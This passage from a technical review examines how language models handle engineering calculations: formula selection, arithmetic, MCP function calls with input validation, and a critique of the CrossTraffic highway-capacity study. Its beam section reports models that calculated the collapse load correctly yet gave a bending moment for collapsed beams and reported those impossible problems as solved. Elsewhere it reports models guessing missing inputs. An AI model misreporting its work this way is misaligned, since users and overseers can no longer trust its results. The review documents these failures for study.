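| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.1 | not tested | not tested | +15.6 |

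The calculator did not change scores for formula selection. Formulas helped the weaker models more. The equation search reduced invented formulas and similar fabrications by 38 percent for GPT-5.2 and 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.2, a single page of formulas worked about as well as searching 847 equations.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the calculator's small effect that arithmetic explains few of strong models' errors and that choosing the formula is the main difficulty. Their figures support this only weakly. Arithmetic counts for 15 of the 100 points, and GPT-5.2 already averaged 1.84 marks out of 2 for it, so perfect arithmetic could add 1.2 points through that criterion. Perfect formula selection could add 1.4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limits are 3.3 and 3.9 points respectively. Six of the seven models with published marks did slightly worse on arithmetic than on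 formula selection, although some of those arithmetic marks may reflect an earlier mistake in the formula.

The share of exact answers is a more direct measure. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 52.4 percent to 57.1 percent with the calculator and to 54.8 percent with the formula sheet. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 33.3 percent to 38.1 percent with the calculator and to 40.5 percent with the sheet. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 42 problems. If that was the sample, GPT-5.2 gained two exact answers from the calculator and one from the sheet, which is too few to rank the two kinds of help.

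The test also favored the equation search, because one of the three sources for its 847 equations was the textbook that supplied the test problems. The collection therefore probably contained most of the equations needed, which may not be true of an engineer's collection in ordinary use.

The scoring model is another weakness. On 62 solutions, its marks agreed reasonably well with a human expert's, but it was somewhat lenient on arithmetic and physical plausibility. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the overall scores are uncertain by 3 to 5 points, which is more than the calculator's whole effect, though they expect differences between conditions to be more reliable than the scores themselves. The overall score can also rise with little improvement in formula selection. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow a seven-step checklist that matched the marking criteria, its score rose by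 7.2 points. Its marks for stating assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61, but those for formula selection only from 1.62 to 1.64.

Zheng and colleagues describe these experiments as pilots and have not tested the methods on other problems. The models are also at least about a year old. The test is good evidence that a calculator cannot correct a badly chosen formula and that supplying formulas helps models that lack them. It does not show how much of a strong model's error comes from arithmetic.

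### Arithmetic as a cause of error

Arithmetic plays a larger role in other tests. Gull and colleagues had eleven models answer 2,250 examination-style problems from five branches of engineering without tools. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models. They looked for the most fundamental error first, so they chose "calculation" only if the set-up, formula, units and signs were right. By majority vote, they attributed 87 of the 137 wrong answers to a calculation slip and 39 to a wrong set-up, a wrong formula or an invented value. Calculation accounted for 88 percent of the experts' labels on easy problems and 57 percent on advanced ones.

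These problems often require less choice of method than the heat-shield problems. One question, on the viscosity of a gas, names the equation to use and writes it out. When a question supplies the procedure, a model can go wrong mainly in the calculation. The results of the two tests are therefore compatible, and each is better evidence about its own kind of problem than about language models in general.

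Supplying the governing equations had a similar effect in both tests. In the test by Gull and colleagues, it raised the score of the weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, from 81.0 to 87.8 percent, but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini. Offering those two models a Python interpreter also made no clear difference, even though calculation slips were their most common error. GPT-5.4 mini used the interpreter on only 18 percent of the problems, but letting it reason at length before answering raised its score from 86.2 to 96.4 percent. A small gain from an optional calculator therefore does not show that arithmetic was unimportant, because the model may not use the calculator when it would help.

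*PHYRD* (2026), a test based on research in theoretical physics, provides a cleaner comparison. Across 209 pairs of answers, tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. Conceptual errors therefore rose from about a third of the combined total to about half.

When software does the arithmetic, a common remaining error is using a familiar method where it does not apply. Ran and colleagues required models to compute every answer to a set of atmospheric science problems by running code. Even the strongest models sometimes used the standard textbook method when the problem's conditions ruled it out, in some cases after explicit instructions not to. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a similar error. The stronger models in that study rarely applied the wrong physics, but they could still give a well-known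 textbook result instead of the one the question asked for.

The best current models make few errors of any kind on well-defined problems. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed only one research calculation in the version of the test closest to real working conditions. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions. Engineering requests are often less carefully written than these problems, and some have no valid answer.

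### Correct limits and impossible designs

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested what models do when a procedure does not apply because the design is impossible. In some questions, they described a steel beam under a load greater than its collapse load and asked for the bending moment left in the beam after the load is removed. That quantity does not exist for a collapsed beam. The model had to either report the problem as solved or say that it could not solve it.

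In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2. Poor arithmetic does not explain these results, because all three models calculated the collapse load to within a small fraction of a percent in separate questions, yet accepted beams loaded 10 or 30 percent beyond it. One question specified 2.211 times the reference load for a beam that would collapse at 1.701 times. Opus 5 stated that the load was too high, but still gave a bending moment and reported the problem as solved.

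The questions were partly at fault because they did not specify which of two beam sections sets the strength at a support. If the stronger section does, 14 of the 20 beams become possible, and many of the accepted answers relied on that assumption or a similar one. But even when Yang and Wang stated the rule explicitly, Opus 5 rejected only 4 of 20.

The newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra did much better, rejecting all 20 impossible beams without rejecting any possible design. The older models Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did as well on a new set of beams when asked only whether each beam could carry the stated load. They rejected every impossible beam, including ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer, and did not reject any possible ones.

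## How a call to a validated function works

When a language model calls a validated function, rule checks can replace the model's judgment about whether the procedure applies. Several models got this judgment wrong when they reported bending moments for collapsed beams. The model still has to choose a function, supply its inputs and report the result.

### The call, step by step

The application starts by asking a server, the program that offers the functions, for a list of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. An entry for the pipe could look like this:

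```json
{
  "name": "darcy_friction_factor",
  "description": "Darcy friction factor for turbulent flow in a full round pipe, from the Colebrook equation",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "diameter_m":  {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "description": "Inner diameter in metres"},
      "roughness_m": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "description": "Wall roughness in metres"},
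      "reynolds":    {"type": "number", "minimum": 4000, "maximum": 100000000, "description": "Reynolds number, no unit"}
    },
    "required": ["diameter_m", "roughness_m", "reynolds"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The application puts this text into the model's prompt, normally without the function's code, so the model has to determine from the name and description whether the function suits the question. The word "Darcy" matters because a function called only `friction_factor` might return the Fanning value.

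A long list of functions makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. *HCM-LLM MCP Server*, crosstraffic's documentation of a road engineering system, describes 33 calculation methods that share three general functions. The system's developers chose this design because 33 nearly identical schemas would fill up the prompt and "blunt tool selection".

For the pipe, the model should return the request shown earlier, with 0.15, 0.000045 and 100,000 as its three inputs. The server then checks the request against the schema and rejects it if an input is missing, if there is an extra one, or if the diameter is written as the text "0.15 m" instead of a number. It also rejects a Reynolds number of 2,000, which is outside the Colebrook equation's range.

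Under the Model Context Protocol, developers describe a function's inputs in JSON Schema. A schema can combine conditions, for instance to accept either of two sets of inputs, but it cannot divide one input by another. Developers therefore have to check a limit on roughness relative to diameter in ordinary code. The protocol requires servers to validate all inputs but lets developers decide what counts as valid.

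If the inputs pass, the server solves the Colebrook equation and returns 0.01947. It can send the number both as text for the model and as a labelled value for other software. The application can then display that value directly, so the engineer does not depend on the model to copy it correctly.

A server can also request more information. If the question gives no roughness, the server could have the application show the user a form asking for the pipe's material. This works only if the model leaves the roughness out instead of guessing. The schema above lists roughness as required, so the model is unlikely to leave it out.

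### Millimetres entered as metres

Datasheets often give the roughness of steel pipe as 0.045 mm. Suppose the model copies 0.045 into `roughness_m`. The relative roughness, which is the roughness divided by the diameter, becomes 0.045/0.15 = 0.3 instead of 0.0003, and the equation becomes

1/√f = −2 log₁₀( 0.3/3.7 + 2.51/(100,000 × √f) ), so f = 0.210

The calculated head loss over 100 m is 3.17 m, almost 11 times the correct 0.294 m. The schema doesn't prevent this, because 0.045 is a non-negative number. The unit appears only in the input's name and description, which the model reads but the validation software doesn't check.

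A rule check can stop the calculation:

```python
if roughness_m / diameter_m > 0.05:
    reject("Relative roughness is above 0.05. Check that roughness_m is in metres.")
```

The limit of 0.05 matches the end of the Moody chart, the standard graph of friction factors. The server returns the message marked as an error, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that applications pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the input and try again. Mentioning the unit in the message points the model to the likely cause. If the message gives only the limit, the model might reduce the number until the function accepts it.

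Smaller slips get through the same check:

| Roughness sent | Cause | Relative roughness | Friction factor | Head loss | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000045 | No error | 0.0003 | 0.0195 | 0.294 m | Passes |
| 0.045 | Millimetres sent as metres | 0.3 | 0.210 | 3.17 m | Rejected |
| 0.0045 | Centimetres sent as metres | 0.03 | 0.0575 | 0.868 m | Passes |
| 0.00015 | Feet sent as metres | 0.001 | 0.0222 | 0.335 m | Passes |
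| 0.000000045 | Metres converted as if they were millimetres | 0.0000003 | 0.0180 | 0.272 m | Passes |

A tighter upper limit on roughness would catch the centimetre slip, which almost triples the head loss. But it would also reject some real pipes, since old riveted steel can have a roughness of several millimetres. A minimum roughness would not help with the last row, because plastic pipes are almost perfectly smooth. That slip is the one that could lead an engineer to choose too weak a pump.

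Changing the inputs would prevent more of these errors than adjusting the limit. The schema could have separate fields for the number and its unit so that the software does the conversion, or it could list materials so that the software looks up the roughness. The model could still pick the wrong unit or material, but an engineer could check "cast iron" more easily than 0.00026. The protocol also recommends showing users the inputs before the call. This is meant to prevent data leaks, but it also gives the engineer a chance to notice a roughness of 45 mm in a 150 mm pipe.

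### Which errors execution removes

Calling a tested function prevents the model from making arithmetic errors and from skipping or misordering steps within the function, such as stopping after one substitution into the Colebrook equation. The model also can't get the equation wrong, because the equation is already in the code. A mistake in the code would affect every answer that relied on it, but a single correction would fix all later answers.

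Running a validated function does not ensure that the model chooses the right function, reads the question correctly or reports the result accurately. If the model invents a plausible roughness value, the function will use it. A rule check can catch a method applied outside its range, but only if someone has written a rule for that limit and the problem shows in the inputs. Oregon's Analysis Procedures Manual's *Segment and Facility Analysis* (2025), a state guide for road engineers, likewise says that conventional software ensures accurate calculations "assuming accurate inputs".

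Splitting a procedure into several functions brings back some of the risk of error. If one function returns the friction factor and another computes the head loss, the model must call them in the right order and copy 0.01947 from the first result into the second call. A single function for the whole calculation avoids this, but is less useful to an engineer who needs only one of the steps.

### CrossTraffic

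Tamaru and Ran's CrossTraffic is a fuller example of the function route. It implements procedures from the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard US reference for estimating how well roads carry traffic. The version in their paper covers two-lane highways, where drivers usually have to use the oncoming lane to overtake. Its core is a library written in Rust. Python programs, a web calculator and a desktop application run this library, and an MCP server offers its functions to language models.

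One example from crosstraffic's documentation illustrates how much work a single call can do. It describes a two-mile stretch of road with no opportunity to overtake, a 2 percent grade and a 50 mph speed limit. The road carries 760 vehicles an hour, 5 percent of them heavy, and has 12-foot lanes, 6-foot shoulders and five driveways or junctions per mile. NCHRP's *Two-Lane Highway Segment Analysis Methodology*, from a US highway research programme, reproduces the manual's equations. Worked by hand, they give:

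free-flow speed = 1.14 × 50 − 0.0333 × 5 − 5/4 = 55.6 mph

peak flow = 760/0.95 = 800 vehicles per hour

average speed = 55.6 − 3.62 × (0.8 − 0.1)^0.417 = 52.5 mph

vehicles stuck behind another = 68 percent

follower density = 0.68 × 800/52.5 = 10.4 per mile

The free-flow speed is the speed drivers would choose on a nearly empty road, and the 0.95 allows for uneven traffic within the hour. The manual grades such a road D if it has between 8 and 12 followers per mile. Calculating the 68 percent alone takes five equations and 23 coefficients from the manual's tables. A model working from retrieved passages would have to find them all and read the correct rows, while a model calling the function supplies 11 numbers.

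NCHRP's *Improved Analysis of Two-Lane Highway Capacity and Operational Performance* describes how researchers obtained the equations by fitting curves to field measurements and simulations. The coefficients come from these fits, not from physical theory, so the inputs need limits.

Tests can miss mistakes in such a large set of numbers. *Transportations Library*, by crosstraffic, describes an early version of the library with four main test cases based on the manual's examples. Many of the tables have a row for each of five classes of hill, and roads with overtaking lanes have separate tables. The four cases may not use every row, so they could miss a mistyped coefficient.

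The library also handles units less well for a language model than for a Rust programmer. Tamaru and Ran describe giving each kind of input its own data type so that the software can enforce consistent dimensions. But an example schema in the server's documentation lists only two inputs, an integer called `segment_index` and an object called `highway_data`. It gives no units or limits and doesn't describe what the object should contain.

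In the Python examples, units appear only in the programmer's comments and are inconsistent. The length of a road segment is in miles, but the length of a curve within it is evidently in feet, because two parts of length 2,640 make up a one-mile segment. If a model used miles for both, it would enter 0.5 for a half-mile curve, and the function would treat it as half a foot.

### The graph and its five rules

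CrossTraffic keeps its input limits in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. Each rule links to the parameter it checks, such as lane width, and to the document and passage that support it. Another link can restrict the rule to certain conditions, such as a particular type of road. Links between parameters record which results depend on which inputs. An engineer can therefore trace a rejected input to the source of the rule, and developers can change a rule without rewriting the calculation.

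Every request goes through four phases:

1. In semantic mapping, the software matches each input to a parameter in the graph and flags any name it does not recognise.
2. In context resolution, it uses the type of road and other conditions to select the rules that apply.
3. In predicate evaluation, it tests the inputs against those rules.
4. In enforcement, it either passes the inputs to the library or rejects the request and returns each violation with its citation.

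Tamaru and Ran list five rules for two-lane highways:

| Input | Accepted values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 9 to 12 feet | Highway Capacity Manual |
| Shoulder width | 0 to 8 feet | Highway Capacity Manual |
| Curve class | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Highway Capacity Manual |
| Overtaking | Constrained, zone or lane | Highway Capacity Manual |
| Curve radius | At least the minimum for the design speed | AASHTO Green Book |

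AASHTO is the association of US state highway departments, and the Green Book is its guide to road design. The radius rule is the only one that compares two inputs. On a curve, the sideways tilt of the road and the friction of the tyres together keep a car from sliding outwards. With speed V in mph, tilt e and friction μ, the minimum radius in feet is about

R = V² / (15 × (e + μ))

US designers usually allow a friction value of 0.13 at 55 mph. With a tilt of 8 percent, the minimum curve radius is then 3,025/(15 × 0.21) = 960 feet, and with 6 percent it is 1,061 feet. PyPI's *Transportation Validator*, the documentation of CrossTraffic's rule checker, gives a radius of 1,000 feet at 55 mph as an example of a valid input. A road authority that limits the tilt to 6 percent would reject that curve, so the rule depends on a local choice as well as on physics.

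Tamaru and Ran's published procedure also checks only the inputs in the request. If the model leaves out the curve radius, the software cannot compare it with the minimum. The library may reject an incomplete request later, but these four phases do not guarantee that it will.

### A perfect score on generated inputs

To test the checker, Tamaru and Ran generated 1,000 sets of inputs. Some had a value just beyond a limit, such as a lane 12.01 feet wide, and others combined a high speed with a tight curve. The checker rejected all 740 invalid sets and accepted all 260 valid ones, taking a median of 0.002 milliseconds per check.

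With no misses in 740 attempts, the true miss rate is probably below 3/740, or about 0.4 percent, for inputs like these. But this is weak evidence about real requests, because the test started with numbers already in the right fields, without a language model reading a question. If a model reads a 10-foot lane as 11 feet, the checker will accept the wrong value because both are within the limits.

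It is also unclear what the 740 rejections were compared with. The paper mentions no independent judge, and the obvious way to label a generated input as invalid is to apply the five rules. If the labels came from those rules, the test shows that the software applies its own rules correctly. This is useful to check, because programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, but it is not evidence that the rules are right or that there are enough of them.

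Tamaru and Ran mention excessive road grades among the test's invalid inputs, but none of their five rules limits the grade, so a road whose only fault was a 30 percent grade would pass all five. PyPI's page for the checker lists ten rules, including a maximum grade of 10 percent, so the test may have used more rules than the paper describes.

Exact limits can also reject valid inputs. A standard 12-foot lane is 3.6576 m wide, which a metric plan might round to 3.66 m. Converted back, that is 12.008 feet, which a strict 12-foot limit would reject. A small tolerance would solve this, but it would have to be less than 0.01 feet to pass a test that counts 12.01 feet as invalid.

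### Simulated roads and 4-metre lanes

Tamaru and Ran also ran the checker on seven maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The maps contain 1,347 road segments, and 86 percent of the checks passed (12,731 of 14,846). On the two urban maps, only 57 and 55 percent passed. Pass rates on the other five ranged from 86 to 92 percent, although Tamaru and Ran describe all five as above 90.

These are percentages of checks, not of road segments. There were about 11 checks per segment, so a segment with one violation could still pass about ten of them. There was no list of correct answers for the maps, so the run shows that the checker works on thousands of inputs from an outside source, but not how often its decisions were right.

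Tamaru and Ran attribute many of the urban failures to lanes 4.0 m wide, or 13.12 feet, which exceed the limit of 12. The manual reduces the estimated speed for narrow lanes and shoulders by

0.6 × (12 − lane width) + 0.7 × (6 − shoulder width)

For a 4 m lane, the first part is 0.6 × (12 − 13.12) = −0.67. Without a limit, the formula would raise the estimated speed by about 0.7 mph, although the manual provides no basis for an increase beyond 12 feet. NCHRP describes lane width as "constrained to" between 9 and 12 feet, which may mean that an engineer should enter 12 for any wider lane and continue. CrossTraffic instead rejects the road, which is more cautious but prevents an analysis that the manual may well allow.

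In either case, a rejection means that the lane is outside the method's range, not that the road is dangerous. Tamaru and Ran blur this distinction. They explain the limit by saying that, according to the manual, excessive width encourages unsafe speeds, and they describe the stress test's rejections as stopping dangerous designs. The evidence for their explanation is weak. The National Academies' *Designing for Target Speed, Volume 1* (2026) found that speeds on the roads it studied did not consistently rise or fall with lane width. A more accurate error message would be "this method does not cover lanes wider than 12 feet".

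Other urban failures came from curves with a radius under 200 feet. The checker applied the correct rule, but it used a default highway speed of 55 mph, which was wrong for these roads. At 25 mph, with the usual friction value of 0.23 and the same 8 percent tilt, the formula gives a minimum radius of 134 feet, so many of these curves may be suitable for a city street.

The five rules do not test for the best reason to reject the urban maps. According to Oregon's Analysis Procedures Manual, any traffic light, roundabout or all-way stop makes a section of two-lane highway an urban street, and this method no longer applies to it. CrossTraffic can use the type of road to select its rules, but it takes that type from the request or a default. A city street with 3.5 m lanes and gentle curves would pass all five rules if the request listed it as a two-lane highway, even though the procedure would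 be invalid.

### Limits missing from the rules

The published rules have other gaps when compared with the manual's equations. On level ground, the manual requires a road segment without overtaking to be between 0.25 and 3 miles long, but neither the paper's five rules nor the package's ten cover segment length. If a question gave a two-mile segment in kilometres and the model entered it as 3.2, the manual's limit would catch the mistake but the published rules would not.

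The rules also accept shoulders up to 8 feet wide, whereas the manual's formula caps them at 6. If the library puts 8 feet directly into the formula, the estimated speed is 1.4 mph too high. If it first reduces the value to 6, the wider range causes no error. The rule alone doesn't show which the library does.

Some wrong values fall within the accepted range. The package accepts speed limits from 15 to 80 mph. If a road's limit were 70 km/h (43 mph) and the model sent 70, the package would accept it, and the manual's starting estimate of speed would be 80 mph instead of 50. No general limit could prevent this, because 70 mph is a legal speed on many US roads. The software could catch it by asking for the unit or by comparing the value with another source, such as a road database.

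CrossTraffic's documentation now describes more than 300 rules from several US standards and a function for requesting clarification when an input is missing or ambiguous. But the standard highway functions still use the shorter list. The full set runs only when the model or its user calls a separate validation function. Otherwise, the model gets a result without most of the checks. Of the 33 methods in the newer version, 24 can check a model's inputs without running the calculation, and the other nine have no separate validation step.

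## The highway capacity experiment: PDF documents against function calls

Tamaru and Ran had four language models analyse a real road, with and without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean absolute error (MAE) rose from 6.1 without help to 9.4 with PDF documents. When the models could call CrossTraffic's functions, all four had an MAE below 0.50.

Function calls did much better than PDF documents, but the conditions differed in several ways at once. The one set of function-call results that the paper prints in full also disagrees with the calculator it should match.

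### The road and its measures

The road is the River Falls Bypass in Wisconsin, which carries state highways 35 and 65. Tamaru and Ran divided it into five consecutive segments. Some are passing zones, where drivers may overtake in the oncoming lane, and the others are "passing constrained", where they may not. The road has curves with superelevation, or sideways tilt.

Drivers on a two-lane highway need a gap in the oncoming traffic and a clear view before they can overtake. When they can't, queues form behind slow vehicles. National Academies' *Rural Highway LOS for Automobiles* (2024) quotes the Highway Capacity Manual on the consequence, which is that such a road can become unacceptable to drivers while it is far from full and average speeds are still high. The manual therefore grades these roads by follower density, the number of vehicles per mile that are stuck behind another. NCHRP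 gives the formula for both kinds of segment:

follower density = (percent followers / 100) × flow / average speed

Flow is the hourly vehicle count divided by the peak hour factor, which allows for uneven traffic and was 0.95 in the earlier example. The grade is called the "level of service". Where the speed limit is at least 50 mph, a road gets an A for up to 2 followers per mile, a B for up to 4, a C for up to 8, a D for up to 12 and an E above 12.

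A model that relies on its training may have learned the wrong version of this procedure. The manual's seventh edition introduced a new method for two-lane highways, but older textbooks and reports describe the earlier one. The Wisconsin transport department's *Traffic Engineering, Operations & Safety Manual* (2025) requires the seventh edition for projects begun since January 2023.

### Four models, three conditions

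The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all now about a year old. Each analysed the River Falls road under three conditions: a baseline, with uploaded PDFs, and with a connection to CrossTraffic's MCP server. Tamaru and Ran compared the models' figures for quantities such as flow, density and speed with those from CrossTraffic's web calculator.

The paper describes performance with PDFs as unstable and says that the documents "frequently" made accuracy worse, although with four models that can mean at most four cases. It also reports that the full system reduced error by more than 94 percent. It does not show the calculation, but a fall from 9.4 to 0.50 is a reduction of 94.7 percent. Measured from the same model's baseline of 6.1, the reduction would be 91.8 percent.

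These averages are hard to interpret because they pool quantities with different units. If the MAE covers one flow, one speed and one density, an MAE of 6.1 means that the three errors add up to 18.3. With the other two values correct, that could be a flow error of 18.3 vehicles an hour, which is 3 percent on this road, or a speed error of 18.3 mph, which is about a third. A low MAE can also include an error that changes the road's grade. If a model reported 3.7 followers per mile instead of 5.1 and made no other error, its MAE would be 0.47, but the grade would change from C to B.

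The reference values also came from the same library that the models could call. A model that sent the library the right inputs and copied the results would have an error of zero even if the library contained a mistake. The MAE for the function route therefore mainly measures how well the models extracted inputs and reported results. A model working from documents had to carry out the whole procedure itself, and any defensible choice that differed from the library's would count as an error. The library's own tests give some protection against mistakes in the reference values, but the paper mentions no outside check of its results for this road.

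### Differences between the conditions

The document condition may not have been retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tamaru and Ran describe its agents as "augmented only with uploaded PDF content". Some chat applications put the whole uploaded file into the prompt, while others search it and pass on selected passages. The paper does not specify which method the agents used, how long the PDFs were, or how the software converted their equations and tables. Its conclusion that RAG "does not guarantee engineering validity" is very likely true, but this experiment may not have tested it.

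It is also unclear what help the models had in the baseline. The caption to the error chart describes the baseline as a "base computational model with Rust-based calculator", and CrossTraffic's library is written in Rust. The discussion mentions baseline agents calling functions in the wrong order, which also suggests that they had functions to call. But CrossTraffic's later documentation describes the baseline for a related test as a model with no server attached.

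The conclusion depends on whether the baseline models had functions. If they had none, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was 6.1 unaided, and function calls could well explain the drop to below 0.50. If they did have the calculator, the error was still 6.1 with functions alone, so something else in the full system must have reduced it.

The full system added document retrieval, functions that calculate, and rule checks on the inputs all at once. Tamaru and Ran conclude that both the functions and the rule checks are essential, but they did not test either without the other. The functions seem more likely to explain the result. River Falls is an existing highway whose true dimensions presumably fall within the limits, so the rule checks would have rejected little unless a model supplied a wrong value.

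crosstraffic's documentation now includes programs for testing four set-ups separately: no server, document search only, the reasoning and validation functions only, and the full system. It gives no results. These tests would show what document search adds by itself, but not what the ordinary calculating functions add, because only the full system includes them.

The paper does not mention repeated runs, and neither does *Toward a Constructive and Interactive Digital Twin* (Tamaru, 2026), a dissertation that reports the same experiment. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase from 6.1 to 9.4 could be due to chance. One model's result on one road also cannot support the conclusion Tamaru draws from it, that language models "struggle massively" with multi-step engineering text, though results from a single road could still reveal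 a serious weakness.

### Semantic hallucination

The term "semantic hallucination", meaning a plausible but invalid procedure, comes from Tamaru and Ran. A sample prompt for their system shows how easily a model could follow such a procedure. Glama's *For two lane highway segments, can you calculate level of service* describes a straight, level segment 0.75 miles long, with no overtaking, a 50 mph limit and 752 vehicles an hour, 5 percent of them heavy. The peak hour factor is 0.94, so the calculation should use a flow of 752/0.94 = 800 vehicles an hour.

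If the road has 12-foot lanes, 6-foot shoulders and no driveways, the manual's equations give these results:

| | Correct procedure | Peak hour factor omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, vehicles per hour | 800 | 752 |
| Average speed, mph | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Percent followers | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Follower density, per mile | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Grade | D | D |

Leaving out one division makes the follower density about 9 percent too low, but the grade stays the same, so a reader has little reason to look for the mistake.

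Tamaru and Ran's explanation fits what other experiments have found about wrong procedures, but they do not count errors of this kind, so the River Falls figures don't show how much these errors contributed to the poor results with PDFs. A high MAE could also come from a misread coefficient, a badly converted table or an arithmetic slip.

### The rubric and the reading gap

Tamaru and Ran also scored the quality of each analysis from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on five criteria:

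| Criterion | What an excellent answer does |
|---|---|
| Methodological fidelity | Cites specific chapters or equations of the manual instead of rules of thumb |
| Parameter extraction | Maps the user's words precisely to the library's data types, including details such as superelevation |
| Analytical orchestration | Traces the analysis in order and links library functions to results |
| Hallucination mitigation | Asks for missing data and refuses to estimate it |
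| Scientific interpretability | Explains why the road gets its grade |

Models with PDFs were better at extracting parameters but often failed at orchestration, giving numbers without showing how they calculated them. Models with functions consistently scored high on methodological fidelity and set out their steps in the manual's order. But like the baseline models, they were unreliable at orchestration and sometimes called functions in the wrong order, skipped intermediate steps or lost track of earlier results.

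The number of steps helps explain this. The crosstraffic documentation lists ten functions for separate parts of the two-lane procedure and one that runs all of it. A model that took the steps one at a time would need eight calls for each of the five segments and one for the overall grade, or 41 in all.

The scoring criteria favour models with functions. A model with only PDFs cannot link library functions to its results, so it cannot meet the description of an excellent score for orchestration. The standard for parameter extraction also refers to the library's data types. The paper does not report who scored the answers, or whether the scorers knew which condition each answer came from.

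The most informative result is that models with functions sometimes ignored context that the user had stated or implied in words, while models with PDFs made better use of it. Tamaru and Ran call this a "reading gap" and attribute it to the function schema, which limits the inputs a model can pass.

Suppose a user mentions that the shoulders disappear where the road crosses a long bridge. The data format that crosstraffic documents has a separate length, grade and speed limit for each segment, but only one shoulder width for the whole road. By the manual's formula for narrow shoulders, the free-flow speed on the bridge should be 4.2 mph lower. A model that enters 6 feet follows the format but loses this information. To keep it, the model would have to analyse the bridge separately or warn the user that the result does not account for the missing shoulders. A model writing out the calculation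 in prose can change the shoulder width for that segment.

In a few cases the schema caused a different problem. When a required input was missing, the strict format encouraged models to guess a value instead of asking for it. The hallucination criterion penalises such guesses.

### Two sets of answers from one library

Before comparing the models, Tamaru and Ran analysed the River Falls road once with the web calculator and once through a language model connected to the same library. They present the two sets of results as consistent. In each cell below, the calculator's value comes first and the language model's second. The last column is not in the paper. It shows the flow implied by the other three values, from rearranging the manual's formula:

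flow = follower density × average speed / (percent followers / 100)

| Segment | Average speed, mph | Percent followers | Follower density, per mile | Implied flow, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.17 / 59.33 | 59.36 / 53.8 | 5.41 / 5.35 | 539 / 590 |
| 2 | 59.90 / 54.14 | 47.98 / 43.0 | 4.32 / 4.90 | 539 / 617 |
| 3 | 56.70 / 56.56 | 56.59 / 51.3 | 5.38 / 5.15 | 539 / 568 |
| 4 | 56.90 / 54.19 | 48.04 / 43.0 | 4.32 / 4.92 | 512 / 620 |
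| 5 | 56.76 / 55.07 | 55.10 / 50.0 | 5.23 / 5.02 | 539 / 553 |

On average, the two sets differ by 2.1 mph in speed, 5.2 percentage points in percent followers and 0.34 in follower density. Tamaru and Ran write that speed and density differ by no more than 0.05 and attribute the differences to rounding in different software environments, but only the density for the whole road (5.09 against 5.05) is that close. They do not comment on percent followers, which differs by about 5 percentage points in every segment.

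Rounding cannot produce gaps this large. Computers normally carry out such calculations to about 16 significant digits, so rounding should not affect the digits in the table. Tamaru and Ran also say the browser calculator runs exactly the same compiled code as the server, which would make a difference even less likely. Tamaru gives the same values and explanation.

The implied flows show that the two sets don't describe the same traffic. The calculator's values give 539 vehicles an hour in four of the five segments, as expected on a road with one traffic count. Segment 4 is the exception, possibly because of a misprint. If its speed were 59.90 mph instead of 56.90, the implied flow would also be 539, and the average difference in speed between the two sets would grow to 2.7 mph.

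The language model's values imply a different flow in every segment, from 553 to 620 vehicles an hour. Rounding in the printed figures could change these flows by only about one vehicle an hour. If vehicles joining or leaving the road had changed the flow, the calculator should have used the changed flows too.

A wrong traffic count alone would not explain the difference. In the manual's equations, the percentage of followers rises with traffic. If the flow in segment 1 were 590 instead of 539, the percentage should rise from 59 to about 62, but the language model reported 53.8. A lower flow could explain the lower percentages but would contradict the densities. Either at least one other input differed, or some of the reported numbers did not come from the library's calculation.

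Wrong inputs are a plausible explanation. Tamaru and Ran report that their models sometimes mistook the type of road, confused units or put a value into the wrong one of two similar inputs. In crosstraffic's data format, `phf` is the peak hour factor and `phv` is the percentage of heavy vehicles, so the two could be confused. The format's example sets them to 0.95 and 5. If a model swapped these values and no rule check caught the error, the 760 vehicles counted would become a flow of 152 instead of 800.

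Some single mistakes could explain part of the River Falls table. Entering a speed limit of 50 mph instead of 55 lowers the manual's starting estimate of speed by 5.7 mph, close to the 5.8 mph difference between the two speeds in segment 2. Classifying a curve one class too sharp lowers the starting estimate on that curve by up to 6.9 mph. But neither mistake would explain why percent followers is too low in all five segments. The language model could also have changed values while reporting them, or the two runs could have used different versions of the library. The cause can't be determined without a record of the function calls.

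The disagreement also casts doubt on the result that all four models had an MAE below 0.50. The reference values for that test came from this same analysis of the road, yet the 15 differences in the table average 2.5, five times the reported limit. Including flow would make the average much larger. Of the three quantities, only follower density has an average difference below 0.50. The table does not name the language model, so it may come from a separate and worse run, or the MAE may cover a different selection of quantities. Publishing the individual outputs of all four models would resolve the discrepancy.

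Tamaru and Ran point out that both sets of results give the road the same overall grade, C. This is weak evidence of agreement because C covers follower densities above 4 and up to 8. The calculator's overall value of 5.09 could fall by 21 percent or rise by 57 percent without leaving that range. Some of the differences also cancel in the figure for the whole road, since the language model's densities are too high in segments 2 and 4 and too low in the other three.

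In segment 2, the calculator's density of 4.32 is 0.32 above the boundary with grade B. The language model's value is 0.58 higher than the calculator's, still in grade C. An error of the same size in the other direction would have given 3.74 and a grade of B.

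## Larger comparisons: documents, model-written code and purpose-built functions

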